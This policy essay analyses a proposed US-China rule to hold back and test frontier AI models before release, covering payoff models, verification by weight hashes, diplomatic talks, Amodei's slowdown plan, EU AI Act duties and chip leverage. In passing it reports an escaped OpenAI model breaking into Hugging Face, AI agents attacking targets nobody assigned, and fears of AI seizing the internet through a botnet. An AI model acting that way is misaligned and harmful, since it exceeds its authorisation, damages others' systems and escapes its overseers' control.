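| Situation | c | m | v | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 1 | 4 | 3 | Impossible |
| Releasing alone gains less | 1 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| As above, with tests half as costly | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 50% |
| First game, with twice the fear of attacks | 1 | 4 | 6 | 83% |
| Releasing alone gains less, and fear doubles | 1 | 1 | 6 | 33% |

Fear alone would be enough to change the two countries' incentives, but each would still have to be very sure that the other would keep to the rule. Beijing's fear might grow. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think China's position could change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has already published the argument that neither country benefits if small groups can use AI to misuse biology.

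In practice, Chinese models trail American ones, which helps explain why Washington could start alone. If the lag is four months and the hold lasts one, the US gets a month of safety without any help from China and loses few customers. With v at 3, c at 1 and a loss of 1 to competitors, gating alone gives the US a payoff of 1, which is better than 0. The dilemma arises when the hold lasts longer than the lag or China catches up.

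China's weaker position also affects which agreements it would sign. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. In the first game, if mutual gating also fixed China in second place and this lowered its payoff by 3, from 2 to −1, China would prefer that both countries release. A release rule with equal holds is easier for China to accept than a limit on development, because Chinese laboratories could still catch up.

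Hedlin adds that a deal on open weights would be easier if the US and China both published frontier open-weight models, because their promises would then be comparable. If the US had no open-weight models capable enough to fall under the rule, the proposal could look like a pretext for crippling China's AI industry. Amazon's Ergo partly answers that objection, but a threshold set just above Ergo's level would still delay only Chinese weights.

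### What each side could check

A government can see some breaches of a release rule within hours and might never discover others.

| What a developer does | How a foreign government could find out | What it still might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes weights | Download and test them | Who had them earlier |
| Sells hosted access | Open an account | Whether every customer gets the same model |
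| Uses a finished model internally | Inspectors, whistleblowers or spies | What the model can do |
| Gives weights privately to an army or a company | Inspectors, whistleblowers or spies | Who has copies |
| Reports that a model passed its tests | Repeat the tests, if it can get the weights | Whether the testers tried hard |

Private transfers are especially hard to detect because even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on a portable drive. An agreement could forbid such transfers, but each government would have to rely mostly on intelligence to know whether the other was complying. A rule that covered only release would not apply to internal use, so it could keep a model from criminals without limiting what either country's armed forces did with it.

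Honest testing is easier to check for open weights than for hosted models. One possible procedure uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file:

1. Before testing, the developer calculates the hash of its weights and gives it to both governments.
2. The home country's testers run the agreed tests and record the scores.
3. When the developer publishes the weights, foreign testers calculate the hash of the download. If the two match, they have the file that the home country tested.
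4. They repeat the tests and compare the scores.

This would reveal a false pass only after publication, when nobody could recall the weights. It would still deter cheating, because a government caught once would lose the other's cooperation on later models. Checks would need to be faster than they have been. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, and *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, reports delays of weeks or months. The study proposes publishing an assessment within 72 hours of a release, which is realistic for automated tests but not for trials with human volunteers.

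Detecting cheating quickly matters if the two countries repeat the first game with each generation of models. If both keep the rule, each gets 2 per generation. A country that cheats gets 4 per generation until the other notices and stops cooperating, and 0 from then on. Suppose a government values each generation at a fraction d of the one before. If the other side notices after one generation, keeping the rule is worthwhile as long as d is at least 0.5. If it takes three generations to notice, d has to be at least 0.79.

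This reasoning fails if one side expects to win outright before the next round. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). A leader who believes that has little reason to value the other side's cooperation on later models.

The American and Chinese governments could already inspect their own companies more closely than a foreigner could. Remler notes that Chinese rules give the authorities access to the training data and parameters of public AI services. But the government that knows the most about a model might also want to hide something about it, whether the model is Chinese or American. Leicht and Singer say that the science of verification is at an early stage and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. They cite a statement in which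 nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to pace AI development deliberately.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the US sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done.

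Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The statement covers one military decision. It does not require either country to test a commercial model, and it does not apply to a hacker who downloads one. The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed.

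Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks and met again in Washington in late September. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange is due by November according to the American statement, and in November according to the Chinese one.

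The quoted terms contain no test, waiting period or definition of an incident, and they don't specify what either government must report or how fast. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A channel could still be very useful after an accident, though it would not delay any release. If an escaped American model broke into a Chinese company's network, as an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack.

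Expectations for the US-China talks were modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. That would help, because the two countries can't apply the same rule until they agree which models it covers. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work, including technical exchanges on how to evaluate models. Brookings lists open-source models and chip export controls among the issues the two sides must still address.

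China's own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, has announced no requirement that members test models before release or hold any back. Remler points out that China's 2023 and 2025 plans for global AI governance are organised around state sovereignty. Foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories would be hard to reconcile with that principle, but shared test methods might not be.

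### Amodei's plan to slow development

On 12 September, two weeks before the dialogue was announced, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, a more ambitious proposal than a release rule. His reasons were that AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI since about the summer, and that in the Hugging Face break-in a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

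His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
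3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spend it making models safer, though he does not want to halt training. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably.

A release hold of constant length shortens the American lead once, by a fixed number of months, while a limit on development can keep shortening it. If American laboratories made nine months' progress each year while Chinese ones made 12, a six-month lead would be gone after two years. This is the continuing loss that Curran wrongly expected from delayed releases. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have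 weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. As with a release hold, how much that helps depends on how much Chinese progress comes from American models.

Beijing replied within two days. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US wanted technological hegemony, according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

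Xiang's objection has force because, if the US withholds chips whatever China does, China's payoff falls by the same amount whether it gates or releases, so the restriction gives it no reason to gate. Chips would affect that choice only if Washington offered more of them for compliance or threatened to cut supplies for a breach. Anthropic argues in *2028* that the US is most likely to succeed in safety talks with China if it keeps its advantage in computing power. That could be right, since American officials have more time to negotiate and lose less by waiting if China is further behind. But the advantage does less to explain why China would agree.

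American critics had different complaints. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but notes that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the state requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without similar state enforcement, Karpf expects evaluators either to seek jobs at the company they are checking or to be outmatched by its better-paid staff. An international rule would have the same weakness if companies paid the inspectors or could send them home.

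*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, moved somewhat closer to Karpf's position on enforcement. It outlined American legislation that would include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is far shorter than that, he considers an international deal probably necessary. He would pause AI research first, to gain time and show Beijing that the US was serious.

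Trump showed no interest in a slowdown, and Leicht and Singer doubted that Congress would act in time. A release rule would require much less of both countries because it would not restrict development. For open weights, each country could download a file to check whether the other was meeting its main obligation.

### Selling into Europe

Governments could also enforce a rule through their own markets, without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act already does this in part, because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there.

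The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a less heavily trained model because of its abilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
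- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

The Act exempts open-weight developers from some of its lighter duties, but not if their model poses systemic risk. It presumes such risk above a threshold of training compute, which Kimi K3 very probably exceeds. K3 would cross that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training text, roughly what Moonshot used for the much smaller Kimi K2. China's own threshold is ten times as high, so a Chinese model can use enough training compute to face European duties while remaining well below China's threshold.

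These duties do not amount to a release gate, because the Act sets no waiting period for such models and does not require the Commission's approval before release. The Commission acts mainly after release. It can demand information, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

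That penalty would hurt the large American companies much more than a Chinese start-up. For Anthropic, 3% of its October run rate of $81 billion would be about $2.4 billion. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, and the Commission might struggle to collect even that from a developer with no European office.

The duties began in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. The four months since then are too short to show whether Chinese developers will comply. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first signatories in August 2025, but no leading Chinese laboratory was.

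An earlier data protection case shows that Europe has more power over a hosted service than over downloadable weights. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the companies behind the app said European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1. The regulator could put pressure on the hosted service because the service depended on other companies that wanted to stay in Italy.

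The Act partly addresses published weights. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there can become responsible for the developer's duties. Regulators can enforce those duties against a bank or software firm in Paris much more easily than against a laboratory in Beijing. Such a company also has reason to choose a model whose developer has already done the tests, which gives Chinese developers a commercial incentive to do them.

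Europe could build on these duties by keeping a systemic-risk model off the market until it had passed. If the US, Europe and their main partners all did this, a country that released early would gain much less. In the example above, the gain from releasing alone falls from 4 to 1 if three quarters of it comes from customers in those markets. China could offer less in return, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their services there. The rule would also have to bind American companies, or Beijing could reasonably call it protectionism.

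### Hosts, repositories and chips

Cloud companies would do much of the enforcing. A rule in both the US and the EU would have covered all five companies outside China that were ready to host Kimi K3 on its first day. Remler recommends that the Commerce Department set standards for how cloud companies test and monitor models from untrusted developers. If European regulators accepted the same tests, a host would need to run them only once. Customers could still get around the joint rule, as they could a purely American one, by renting bare machines or using Huawei's.

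Controls on repositories would be less effective. Hugging Face could refuse to list a large model until its developer supplied a test record, and China could ask the same of ModelScope. This would catch careless developers and make ordinary users less likely to find an untested model. A determined developer could still release weights without a repository by sharing a file-sharing link, as the French company Mistral did in December 2023.

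Chips matter earlier, before a model exists. Hedlin cites an estimate that the US hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so Washington has a lot to offer or withhold. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between trading American technology controls in deals with China and enforcing them firmly, and predicts something in between. Selling chips in return for compliance with a release rule would help Chinese developers catch up, and the shorter lag would make a long American hold more damaging if the deal later broke down. If Washington withheld chips whether or not China complied, the lag would lengthen, but Washington would have less to offer.

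### Developers in other countries

A rule adopted by only the US and China could cover most frontier models today. According to a count Hedlin cites, American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, while France and Britain produced one each. But developers in other countries would still be free to release their models, so the rule's safety gain would last only until one of them reached the same level.

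Training a model of a given capability gets cheaper every year. If better methods keep making training about six times as efficient annually, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. Far more companies could afford to train it, and it would be below both the EU's threshold and China's. A developer that disliked the rule could also move abroad, as the company behind Manus did.

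Trust is also harder when more countries are involved. In the second game, a government needs to be 67% confident that nobody else will release. If two other countries decide independently, it must be about 82% confident in each, and if four do, about 90%. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* disputes an earlier proposal by Amodei, arguing that excluding much of the world weakens both verification and legitimacy. Excluded governments would have no say in the tests and little reason to report a breach.

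A smaller country might join to get access to markets, test results or models under review. Chips could be a stronger incentive. Most developers outside China train on American chips, and Washington could make licences under the November export rule easier to get for countries that apply the release rule. Huawei will probably remain too short of chips for some years to supply many of the countries that refuse.
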